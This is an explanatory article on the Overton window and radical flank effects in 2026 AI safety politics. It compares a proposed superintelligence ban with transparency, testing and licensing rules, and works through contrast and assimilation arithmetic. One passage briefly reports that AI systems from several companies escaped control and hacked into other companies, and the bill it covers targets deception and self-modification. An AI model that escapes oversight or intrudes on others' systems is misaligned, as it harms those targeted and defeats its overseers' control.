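# Overton Window Shifts and Radical Flank Effects in AI Safety Demands

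## What is the dispute over extreme demands in AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, through technical research and law. Some campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. Others want rules that let AI development continue but require companies to take steps such as publishing their safety plans or reporting accidents. The two groups often share the same fears and sometimes the same funders, but they disagree about whether demanding a ban makes governments more or less likely to adopt the rules.

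Demands for AI regulation in the United States in 2026 include a permanent ban on superintelligence and a much milder federal reporting law. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to impose the ban. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out prison terms of up to 20 years for people who evade the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. California already has a state version of the reporting law, SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and tell the state about serious incidents. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53 and has argued for a federal transparency standard.

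The dispute is over whether calling for a ban on building certain AI systems makes a milder measure, such as an incident-reporting law, easier or harder to pass. A legislator who has just heard a colleague propose prison for building an AI system may find incident reporting modest by comparison, or may dismiss the whole subject as the concern of cranks and reject both measures. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* includes both predictions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told the magazine that a hardline wing can raise a topic's profile so that "all boats rise", or can tarnish everyone, particularly if some of its people turn violent. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht is more worried, and thinks a popular movement exposes reasonable organisations "to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Both are stating expectations rather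 than presenting evidence about AI.

### The vocabulary

The Overton window is the range of policies a politician can back at a given time without seeming too extreme to the public. It is named after Joseph Overton, an analyst at a free-market think tank in Michigan who developed the idea in the 1990s. Many people who call for a ban on superintelligence hope to shift the window, so that once a senator can propose a ban without losing office, a law requiring testing should look safe by comparison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, which suggests that the demand was still at the edge of the window or outside it in September 2026.

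A radical flank is a group within a movement whose demands or tactics people see as more extreme than those of the movement's other groups. The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the term in a 1975 book on the women's movement to describe revolutionary groups that made other feminists appear respectable by comparison. The sociologist Herbert Haines later coined "radical flank effect" while studying how Black militancy affected mainstream civil rights organisations. The effect is positive if the radical flank causes moderates to gain support, money or concessions, and negative if it causes them losses.

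Most of the difficulty is in establishing causation. Suppose support for AI testing rises in the same months in which campaigners call for a ban. The ban may have made testing look mild, or something else may have prompted both. In 2026, an obvious candidate was the recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies. Sanders' announcement relies heavily on these admissions. News like that can increase support for both a ban and a reporting law without either demand influencing the other.

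"Radical" is also a relative term, and calling a group radical doesn't mean it is right or wrong. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation to slow the most advanced AI but called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The ban's supporters consider this too weak, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported safety experts' warnings that the proposal would still allow dangerous progress. President Trump, meanwhile, was attacking what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and from his position Amodei's speed limits look extreme.

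### From transparency reports to a permanent ban

The mildest demand is disclosure. Besides SB 53, New York has the RAISE Act and Illinois has SB 315, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to report serious incidents. Even disclosure rules are hard to enforce. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 and had not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this partly to legal uncertainty about what the duty covers.

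Mandatory testing and audits come next. Amodei argues for them by analogy with aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework of this kind for Congress, and said it was more confident about some parts than others. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Independent testers would assess the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. The government could then block or delay a release.

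A Senate draft of September 2026 includes the same power to block unsafe models. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would also place a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. The bill is stronger than a disclosure requirement, yet it could wipe out disclosure rules that states have already passed. Ranking demands from mild to strong is convenient, but real bills don't always fit the order.

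Licensing goes further than testing because a developer must have permission before it acts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. The fullest licensing proposal before Congress in 2026 was in the Sanders–Casar bill itself. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Firms would submit plans to the department before development and need its final approval before public release.

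The next demands after licensing are to slow or stop AI development under stated conditions. Some AI companies have made such pledges themselves. Sanders' office quotes Meta and OpenAI, which both said in 2025 that they would stop development if a system exceeded their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic, which made a similar commitment in 2023 to "pause the scaling". Sanders complains that none of them has done anything meaningful to back up these pledges. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign from the Center for AI Safety, goes further and asks for a global slowdown now, through international agreements.

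In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank working on large-scale risks from technology, released a statement asking for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would be lifted only once there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who denies that this is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Most newspaper readers would probably still see a ban, since the people making a demand don't control how extreme it sounds.

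The Sanders–Casar bill has no such exit for superintelligence, which it would ban permanently. Its pause on other advanced AI would end once the new department had written safety rules, and Casar stressed that the pause would not apply to many AI systems. The two texts also differ in what they prohibit. The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The bill's official summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a much lower bar. The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities such as deceiving humans or modifying one's own functions, a ban that could cover systems well short of superintelligence.

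Disclosure, testing, audits and licensing all count as moderate regulation because they allow development to continue under conditions. The maximal demands are a halt to frontier AI and a ban on superintelligence. Conditional slowdowns fall in between, and people classify them differently depending on their own views.

### Who makes the maximal demands

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and has about 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It is hard to classify because it makes both extreme and moderate demands. It wrote the superintelligence statement, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for what it calls commonsense AI safety rules at the federal and state levels.

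Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 under another name. For two decades it worked mainly on the theory of how to make a very capable AI safe, but its leaders came to believe that this research would not succeed in time. Since 2024 MIRI has put public persuasion ahead of research, and it wants governments to agree to an international halt to advanced AI development. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

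ControlAI, a London campaign group, takes the argument to legislators and the press. Its head, Andrea Miotti, published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) in *Time* on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Miotti urges governments to act now and not wait for another "warning shot". Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that bills in both Britain and the United States seek to ban the technology.

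PauseAI is a grassroots movement that Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in May 2023. Its name comes from an open letter two months earlier, in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Holly Elmore leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, launched an offshoot called Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans.

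These groups are less separate from the rest of the movement than the word "flank" suggests. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

### Why demands and tactics need separating

PauseAI and Stop AI have broadly similar goals but split over how to achieve them. Stop AI's founders wanted to break the law through civil disobedience, and for that reason "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI forbids its members any illegal activity, and instead holds demonstrations and lobbies members of Congress. Stop AI later protested at OpenAI's premises, and in December 2025 Reichstadter was jailed for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from them. The group says it removed both founders in 2025 and is committed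 to nonviolence.

PauseAI is radical in its demand and conventional in its tactics, while Stop AI has been radical in both. Insulate Britain used radical tactics for a mild demand, annoying the public by blocking major roads to get houses insulated. Some tactics are hard to classify. Michael Trazzi's week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025 was lawful and peaceful, but far more drastic than writing to an MP.

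The distinction matters because "the radicals hurt us" can mean two things. It can mean that the public finds a ban on superintelligence absurd, in which case moderates should worry about PauseAI and the Sanders bill. Or it can mean that people dislike blockades and threats, in which case a polite campaign for a ban may do no damage. Studies of road blockades or riots are weak evidence about the harm a senator does by introducing a bill. Critics of the AI safety movement tend to conflate the two claims, especially since the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, because the suspect had posted on PauseAI's online forum.

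### What an effect could be an effect on

Even when demands are separated from tactics, people who claim a radical flank effect may mean different gains or losses. One is support for a moderate group. The Alliance for Secure AI is a fair example. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act, then asked for "a more measured approach". If the ban bill leads more people to trust or join the Alliance, that is a positive effect.

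Support for a moderate policy is different from support for its advocates, since a voter can want mandatory audits and dislike everybody who campaigns for them. Polls on policy also make it harder to label demands as moderate or radical. A survey that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement found that 73% of Americans favour robust AI regulation, and 64% oppose developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on this question, so its poll deserves some caution. Still, if the 64% figure is even roughly right, most Americans support a demand that looks radical in the Senate.

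Haines used money as the measure for the civil rights movement, which has the advantage of being countable. Money is harder to count in AI safety because the same institute funds both PauseAI and a campaign for ordinary regulation. Media framing, meaning how journalists describe moderates and whom they group them with, can shift within a day of a single incident, long before opinion or donations do.

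Most advocates ultimately want laws, which are the hardest outcome to trace to any one cause. In mid-September 2026, the Senate had received or was about to receive a bill from John Kennedy requiring a shutdown mechanism in AI systems, a bipartisan safety bill from Josh Hawley, and Bernie Sanders' ban on artificial superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators of both parties expected none of them to move. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also described the ban as unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much less sweeping rules. Senator Mark Warner explained the inaction by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," without attributing it to radical flank effects or the Overton window.

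## Where did the Overton window come from, and what does it claim?

The Overton window began as a fundraising tool. Joseph Overton was an engineer at Dow Chemical in Midland, Michigan, who volunteered for the town's new free-market think tank, the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, and joined its staff in 1992. On the Mackinac Center's podcast, his colleagues Larry Reed and Joseph Lehman recalled that Overton needed to show donors why they should pay for an organisation that could not pass laws. He made a cardboard mock-up of a brochure with a sliding window, but the brochure proved too difficult and expensive to produce. He called the idea the window of political possibilities.

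Overton died in a plane crash in June 2003, aged 43, and The New Republic noted in 2016 that he had never written the idea down. The surviving accounts come from people who worked with him and had an interest in promoting their think tank. The main source is Lehman, who later became the Center's president. In *The Overton Window*, Lehman (2010) recalls that Overton described the idea to him in the mid-1990s, and that he and his colleagues named it after Overton. Lehman built a presentation around it and gave it dozens of times, mostly to people from other think tanks.

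The Center published its first essay on the subject for a general audience in January 2006. Russell (2006), a graduate student and former summer intern there, asked readers to imagine a yardstick standing on end, with the most extreme policies on an issue at its two ends and every gradation in between. Only the policies within one stretch of the yardstick are politically possible at any time. Overton stood the scale upright to avoid comparison with left and right. He put the policies with the least government intervention at the top, which he labelled "more free", and those with the most at the bottom.

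Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, a politician there could propose small changes to homeschooling rules but could not seriously consider charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. By 2006, Russell wrote, candidates could support charter schools without losing, and in parts of the state they could run on a universal tuition tax credit. The bottom edge of the window had also risen, making it politically unwise to restrict homeschooling. Russell attributed these shifts to citizens learning about the alternatives and seeing them succeed elsewhere. He concluded that think tanks should focus on changing what people believe, since politicians will follow. In The Tribune's *A political strategy that works*, a contemporary of Overton's remembered the advice more bluntly, as being that meeting politicians is a waste of time and that it is better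 to meet donors and voters.

### How it became advice to be extreme

Joshua Treviño, a conservative blogger who worked at a free-market think tank, took the idea online in April 2006. He added six degrees of acceptance that an idea passes through on its way to becoming law: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and policy. Mises Wire later described unthinkable ideas as too radical for public discussion, and radical ideas as ones activists debate outside the mainstream. Treviño also wrote out a nine-step scale for schooling, from no government involvement to the state taking children from their parents. He placed Michigan's 2006 window between school vouchers and restrictions on private schools, and wrote that the "conscious decision to shift the Overton window is yielding its results".

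In May 2006 a writer on the liberal site Daily Kos quoted most of Treviño's post and drew a new lesson from it: "You win policy debates by crafting arguments for extreme positions". The writer argued that Republicans introduced radical ideas, took the initial criticism, and made previously radical ideas look moderate by comparison. Treviño had described ideas becoming normal step by step, and the quoted passages do not mention comparison. Still, Treviño, one of the concept's main promoters, emailed the writer to say that the post had it "pretty much right", with the caveat that the method creates political possibilities but does not in itself win elections or pass laws. The popular reading is therefore nearly as old as the first published essays.

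Glenn Beck, then a Fox television host, gave the term a far larger audience. When he told viewers in November 2009 that politicians move the window, Lehman (2009) replied that this was "a rare and special case", and that politicians mostly react to what is already acceptable. Beck's thriller *The Overton Window* came out the following summer. Its villain is a public relations executive who uses the window to impose his aims on an unsuspecting public. One character explains that the plotters put "a false extreme at both ends" so that the middle looks moderate. According to The New Republic, the novel sold 329,000 copies in six months and established the popular view of the window as a conspiratorial trick.

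People have since used the term more loosely. The Mackinac Center (2025) collected examples from Elon Musk and Vice President JD Vance, and a New York Magazine remark that the film *Cats* had shifted the Overton window of what human eyes can process.

### Three claims with one name

People who invoke the window may be making any of three claims. The constraint claim is that politicians back only policies they think they can support and still be re-elected. The persuasion claim is that arguments, evidence and social movements shift this range of policies, usually over years. The provocation claim is that voicing an extreme demand shifts the range quickly, even if nobody comes to agree with it, because milder proposals look reasonable beside it.

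Lehman held both the constraint claim and the persuasion claim. He wrote in 2010 that policy change follows political change, which follows social change, and that the public may take up a think tank's ideas only years later. In The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, he allows that there is no single mechanism for shifting the window but insists that it "always involves persuading the people to prefer, or at least accept, a new policy". He accepts that the window can move fast, as it did in the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments closed businesses and restricted gatherings in ways the public would not have tolerated weeks earlier. But the virus caused that shift, not a campaigner's demand. Senator Warner's "holy heck moment" fits the same kind of explanation, in which an event moves the window.

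Lehman has also rejected the provocation claim. In Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, Matthew Yglesias quotes him complaining that journalists treat the window as a tool for manipulation. Lehman compares this to saying that gravity exists for dropping pianos on people's heads.

Still, the Mackinac writers aren't cautious about radical policies. Russell advised people with a good idea outside the window to shift the window. The New Republic goes further and credits Overton himself with the view that one should argue for a currently "unthinkable" idea instead of minor changes to an accepted one, but the Center's own accounts don't record him saying so. Even in The New Republic's version, the advocate states the idea cogently and starts an informed discussion, so the method is still persuasion.

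The persuasion claim and the provocation claim therefore differ in how a demand is supposed to change listeners' minds, not in how extreme the demand is. A campaigner who asks for a ban on superintelligence, hoping that listeners will come to want one, is following Overton's advice. If the campaigner makes the same speech so that listeners will settle for incident reporting, they are relying on the provocation claim.

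Yglesias calls the provocation claim the "mutant" version and thinks it appeals to activists because it excuses weak arguments. His example is the activist handbook *Beautiful Trouble*, which advises people who want a public health insurance option to promote those campaigning for single-payer insurance, under which the government insures everyone. He concedes that making a proposal look moderate by comparison sometimes works. Joe Biden's 2020 health plan would have looked aggressively liberal in 2012, but it looked fairly moderate after Bernie Sanders campaigned for single-payer. Yglesias argues that Sanders helped because single-payer is a reasonable policy that Canada already has. By contrast, he writes that "Abolish the police" made police reform a subject Democratic leaders wanted to avoid.

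These are single cases in which many other things were happening. The distinction is also hard to apply in advance, because anyone who supports a ban on superintelligence thinks it is the reasonable kind of extreme demand.

The Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window* makes a similar critique. It argues that activists who invoke Overton are really thinking of anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against the first one seen, so that a $1.5 trillion programme looks cheap beside a $40 trillion one. The essay also disputes a favourite success story. The slogan "Abolish ICE", aimed at the US immigration enforcement agency, became mainstream in the same period as revelations that the government was separating children from their parents at the border. The essay credits the revelations rather than the slogan. That is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't show which was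 responsible. Anchoring is at least testable, and political scientists have since run survey experiments on whether an extreme proposal makes a milder one more popular.

### Can anyone find the edges?

The constraint claim sounds close to common sense, but its supporters seldom say how to locate the window before politicians act. In its current explanation, the Mackinac Center infers the window from politicians' behaviour. The United States once banned alcohol, so the ban was presumably inside the window at the time. Virtually no politician now proposes abolishing all government involvement in education, so that policy must be outside. But if the window is just the set of policies that politicians support, then "politicians support only policies inside the window" is true by definition and explains nothing.

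Michigan's right-to-work law shows how easily this happens. Such laws stop unions and employers from making workers pay for union representation. Lehman counts the law among the Center's successes and describes it as an idea that went from unthinkable to popular. In 2023 a Democratic legislature and governor repealed it. Someone who infers the window from legislation would conclude that it had moved back. Lehman instead cites polls showing that the public still dislikes compulsory support for unions, and he suspects that some legislators who voted for repeal are worried about the next election. On his reading, the window didn't move and the legislators acted outside it, but the concept fits both explanations equally well.

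Lehman once made a prediction that could have failed. In 2009 he wrote that senators were reluctant to support President Obama's health care bill because it was outside the window. The bill passed anyway, and in July 2010 he wrote that the November elections would show whether its supporters would suffer "Overton's Revenge". Democrats lost 63 seats in the House of Representatives. But the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm election, so the result is only weak support for his prediction. The law has also survived repeated attempts at repeal, which counts against Russell's stronger statement that only initiatives within the window will succeed.

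A proper test would need a measure of the window that doesn't depend on what politicians do. Researchers could ask voters in advance which positions would lose a candidate their vote, then check whether candidates avoid those positions and whether those who take them lose. Lehman's account is less definite. He calls the exact bounds "a judgment call" and admits that the window lends "a slight appearance of precision" to what might otherwise seem a guess. He defends the concept as a description of one big thing, that legislators act within limits set by the public. That is fair, but it gives an advocate little help in deciding whether a particular bill falls inside the window.

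Treviño's six degrees don't solve the problem, because writers disagree about where on the list the window begins. Treviño rated school vouchers "acceptable" and put them inside Michigan's window, even though they had recently lost badly there. The New Republic places "acceptable" policies just outside it.

Some researchers have tried to define the window formally. *POW* (2025) applied it to large language models by telling them to take on extreme political positions, recording which views they would express, and treating the limits as each model's window. The researchers acknowledged that the field still has room to develop standardised measures, and that their method did not identify which propositions made a view unacceptable. Language models also don't face re-election, the pressure Overton had in mind.

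*Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026), a simulation study, contains a more useful definition. Each simulated person holds an attitude on a topic, represented by a number $a$, and there are two kinds of window. The "hard" window has a fixed width $w_H$ centred on zero, and anyone who expresses an attitude with $|a| > w_H/2$ incurs a penalty. The "soft" window runs from the lowest to the highest attitude that a person remembers others expressing, and expressing an attitude outside that range incurs the penalty.

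The two definitions have opposite implications for provocation. If the window is hard, extreme talk cannot move it. If it is soft, one person who voices an attitude above the current maximum widens the window for everybody who remembers hearing it. A modeller who chooses the soft window has therefore assumed a version of the provocation claim, not found evidence for it. Even then, the wider window only lowers the penalty for expressing extreme views. It does not lower the penalty for a moderate view that was already inside the range, though most people who use the provocation claim hope that the moderate view will benefit.

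### Whose opinion sets the limits?

Lehman's definition refers to what officeholders believe they can support and still survive politically, and those beliefs may be wrong. Reed and Lehman's podcast conversation includes the same qualification, that officials are bound by what is popular "or at least their sense of what is popular". Senators who think voters find a ban on superintelligence absurd will avoid it, even if most voters would agree with it or not care. A campaign could then shift the window by correcting the senators' beliefs, without changing any voter's mind.

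It is also unclear which part of the public matters. In the Mackinac Center's account of another interview, the pandemic shifted what society, "or at least a critical part of society", would accept. The critical part could be primary voters, donors or newspaper editors, and these groups disagree. The New Republic argued in 2016 that the United States no longer had a national window, only one for the Republican base and another for Democrats. It also objected that talk of moving the window directs attention to a handful of activists and away from voters. In its view, Donald Trump did not have to move the consensus, because he appealed to people who already found his proposals desirable. If Sanders can propose a ban in his bill and keep his safe Vermont seat, that shows little about what a senator in a closely contested state could risk.

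Other definitions are based on public discussion instead of votes. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* described the window as the acceptable range of public discourse. A policy can be acceptable to discuss even if politicians would lose elections for supporting it, so extensive newspaper coverage of a superintelligence ban might shift the window under the Monitor's definition but not under Lehman's.

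Once discourse is the standard, journalists become part of the process. Clayman (2017), in *The Micropolitics of Legitimacy*, studied reporters' questions to politicians in broadcast interviews and at news conferences. He found that the two sides struggle over both where a politician stands and whether that position is legitimate. Politicians tend to treat marginal or extreme views cautiously, while journalists pursue those views vigorously.

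### Better specified relatives

The media scholar Daniel Hallin had already described something similar in his 1986 book on press coverage of the Vietnam War. Hallin divided the topics journalists cover into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists assume everyone agrees and feel free to share the view. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, they quote both sides and try to be neutral. In the sphere of deviance, they ignore a view or treat it as beyond serious debate.

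Hallin's spheres are easier to test than the Overton window because Hallin specified who is judging and what to look for. A researcher can count how often news stories about a proposed AI ban quote a supporter on equal terms and how often they present one as a curiosity. Hallin also explained how views move between the spheres. He argued that coverage of the Vietnam War grew more critical as consensus in Washington broke down, which suggests that dissenting officials influenced coverage more than protesters did. On that account, a senator's proposal for a ban should change coverage more than the same proposal from a protest group.

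Vicente Valentim's 2024 book, *The normalization of the radical right*, explains how political behaviour can change quickly while attitudes barely move. He argues that many people who now vote for radical-right parties already held radical-right views but hid them because they thought others would find them unacceptable. Politicians therefore underestimated the demand, and the parties were left with less skilled leaders who could not mobilise even the voters who agreed with them. Manalachioaei's (2026) review, *The Normalization of the Radical Right*, outlines the book's three stages, in which views are latent, an event such as the 2015–2016 refugee crisis activates them, and they then surface in public and at the polls. The book combines data on 1,325 parties in 51 countries with case studies of Germany, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom.

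Unlike Overton, Valentim has a way to measure stigma. *Social norms and stigmatized political behavior* measures it as the proportion of a party's official vote that people admit to in surveys after the election. If a party wins 10% of the vote and only 6% of respondents say they voted for it, many of its voters are probably hiding their choice. As Valentim explained on the Oxford politics blog OxPol, people are more likely to follow their own preferences instead of the norm when their behaviour is more private, so the gap between ballot and survey reflects the norm's influence.

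Valentim (2018), in *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support*, a paper he published in final form in 2021, used this idea to ask what happens when a radical-right party enters parliament. He ran three studies:

- He compared parties on either side of the vote threshold for winning seats. Parties just above and just below it should be much alike, apart from having seats.
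- He compared how much people said they liked these parties under different modes of interview.
- He tracked how far people under-reported voting for the UK Independence Party before and after it entered Parliament.

All three supported his argument that voters admit their support more readily once the party has seats. Manalachioaei objects that surveys of reported votes can be biased, that the book relies heavily on Western European cases, and that it underrates other causes such as economic crises.

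Valentim's theory falls between the persuasion claim and the provocation claim. Rapid change is possible, but only where many people already hold the view in private. The trigger in his studies is winning seats in parliament, which takes much more than voicing a demand. The theory fits AI only loosely, because the Americans who tell pollsters they oppose building superintelligence are evidently not hiding their view, though senators may still underestimate how many of them there are. The theory also explains how a radical position itself becomes acceptable. When voters stop hiding their support for a radical party, a mainstream conservative rival doesn't necessarily gain, and it may lose some of those voters.

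## How could an extreme demand help or hurt a moderate one?

A call to halt AI might help a campaign for transparency rules by making the rules look mild, by frightening a government into a smaller concession, or by drawing attention to the subject. It might also hurt the campaign if listeners lump the two demands together, opponents encourage them to, companies organise against both, or members and money go to the groups that ask for more. Several of these things can happen at once. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, give the example of an armed group that protects peaceful activists from state violence but also puts people off joining them, with a net effect of zero. So a study that finds no overall effect doesn't rule out separate effects that cancel out.

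### Contrast

The contrast effect is the tendency to judge something as milder after seeing a more extreme example beside it. *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, by the psychologist Allen Parducci, describes an experiment in which people turned over cards to win small sums and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents per card, with larger sums more common. Another won between 7 and 27 cents, with smaller sums more common. Both groups won 14 cents on average, but the mean rating was 4.5 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. Parducci has found similar patterns for the size of squares and the sweetness of lemonade.

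Parducci's explanation is that people judge an item partly by its place in the range of items they have in mind. Rufus Pollock's *Theories of Contextual Judgement* gives the formula for this part of the judgement, which for policies could measure perceived extremity:

$$\text{perceived extremity} = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}$$

Here $x$ is the policy's own position, and min and max are the mildest and strictest policies the audience has heard of.

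An example with invented numbers shows how this might work for AI. Policies sit on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a halt), with transparency rules at 3 and licensing at 6. An audience that has heard only of no rules, transparency and licensing sees transparency as 3/6 = 0.5 of the way up the range. Once campaigners demand a halt, the top of the range moves from 6 to 10, and the same transparency rules are 3/10 = 0.3 of the way up.

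Licensing drops further, from 1 to 0.6. A policy at position $x$ drops by $x/6 - x/10 = x/15$, so in this example a halt demand helps the strongest moderate regulation most and helps a voluntary code of conduct, at position 1, very little.

The example leaves out the other half of Parducci's theory. People also judge an item by its rank, meaning how many of the items they have met are below it. Pollock notes that experiments suggest people weight range and rank about equally. Transparency starts in the middle of three options, with a rank score of 0.5, which falls to 0.33 when the halt is added as a fourth. Averaging range and rank gives 0.32, close to the 0.3 from range alone. Rank matters more when campaigners repeat the call for a halt. If the audience hears it three times, the range score stays at 0.3, because the first call already set the top of the range, but the rank score falls to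 0.2.

Contrast requires that the demand for a halt be new to the audience. For someone who knows about the Sanders–Casar ban, the scale already includes a ban, so another call for one can affect only the moderate demand's rank. The audience must also judge both demands on the same scale. A listener who regards a halt as science fiction and incident reporting as ordinary paperwork may never compare them.

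*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) proposes that when a radical group makes a moderate one look less extreme, people identify with the moderate group more and so support it more. Identifying with a group means seeing its members as people like oneself, and most people think of themselves as reasonable. People may also assume that everyone else prefers the moderates, and follow what they take to be the common view. In the paper's experiments, radical tactics made the moderate group look less extreme and increased identification and support, but radical agendas had little effect on how extreme the group looked.

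Neither path helps much with voters who think transparency rules are useless. After hearing a demand to halt AI development, they may see the rules as milder without liking them any more.

### Assimilation

The assimilation effect is the reverse. People judge something as more extreme because they group it with an extreme example. The same example can cause either effect. Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, asked some students at the University of Mannheim to name politicians involved in the Barschel scandal, a West German affair somewhat like Watergate. The other students got this question only at the end. All of them rated politicians' trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 11.

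Among students who first rated politicians in general, recalling the scandal lowered the average rating from 5.0 to 3.4. Among those who first rated three named politicians who had no part in it, recalling the scandal raised the average from 4.9 to 5.6. Bless and Schwarz explain the difference by whether the category being judged includes the guilty politicians. The category "politicians" includes them, so recalling them lowers its rating. Because a category of one particular person cannot include them, people use them as a standard of comparison instead, which makes that person look honest.

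The study had only 32 participants, eight in each group, and the rise for the named politicians was statistically weak. Bless, Igou and colleagues later found the same two-way pattern in *Reducing context effects by adding context information*. Both effects shrank when the researchers brought more politicians to participants' minds, which suggests that one extreme group matters less to people who already know many groups.

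Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the same demand for a halt could hurt "the AI safety movement" and help a named bill. A senator's aide who asks what the AI safety people want is judging a broad category that includes MIRI and PauseAI, while an aide who asks what SB 53 requires is judging one law and can compare it with a ban on superintelligence. The order in which people consider the two may also matter. Students who recalled the scandal and then rated the three named politicians went on to rate politicians in general at 5.5, compared with 4.1 for students who had not recalled it. By analogy, a moderate campaigner would do better to get the bill discussed before the movement.

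Bless and Schwarz expected some audiences to react differently. Someone who already dislikes a politician may count that person among the crooks, which removes the contrast. Loyal party supporters may see a guilty politician from their party as untypical, so the association does not harm the party. Similarly, someone hostile to AI regulation might see every supporter of testing as secretly supporting a ban, while a sympathetic listener might see the ban's supporters as a fringe. Simpson and colleagues add that timing could matter. People in their experiments read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably favours contrast. If months pass between the two, the memory of the radicals may colour the first impression of the moderates.

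The toy example can include assimilation as well. Suppose the audience judges the transparency campaign partly on its own position and partly on the position of the people calling for a halt, whose score is 1. Let $w$ be the weight on the campaign's own score of 0.3, so that the flank gets $1 - w$. The campaign's perceived extremity is then

$$0.3w + (1 - w) = 1 - 0.7w$$

Transparency scored 0.5 before anyone mentioned a halt. The formula gives 0.5 again when $w$ is about 0.71, so the gain from contrast disappears once the flank's weight reaches about 29%. Above that weight, transparency looks more extreme than if nobody had asked for a halt.

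Licensing behaves differently because it already had the top score of 1. Its score becomes $0.6w + (1 - w)$, which is below 1 unless the audience ignores the licensing proposal altogether. This is partly an artefact of starting licensing at the top of the scale, but the mildest campaigners do gain least from contrast and have the most to lose by association.

### What opponents can do to the comparison

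Opponents can extend the other end of the scale. Suppose they respond to the demand for a halt by demanding a federal law that bars states from regulating AI, and the audience places this at −4. Transparency's score becomes (3 + 4)/(10 + 4) = 0.5, which cancels the gain.

| Policy | Position | Before the halt demand | After the halt demand | After the opponents' demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI rules | −4 | | | 0 |
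| No rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Transparency | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Licensing | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| Halt | 10 | | 1 | 1 |

Having no rules used to be the mildest option, but now it looks like a compromise. Anyone who uses an extreme demand to make a moderate one look reasonable is therefore betting that the other side won't do the same.

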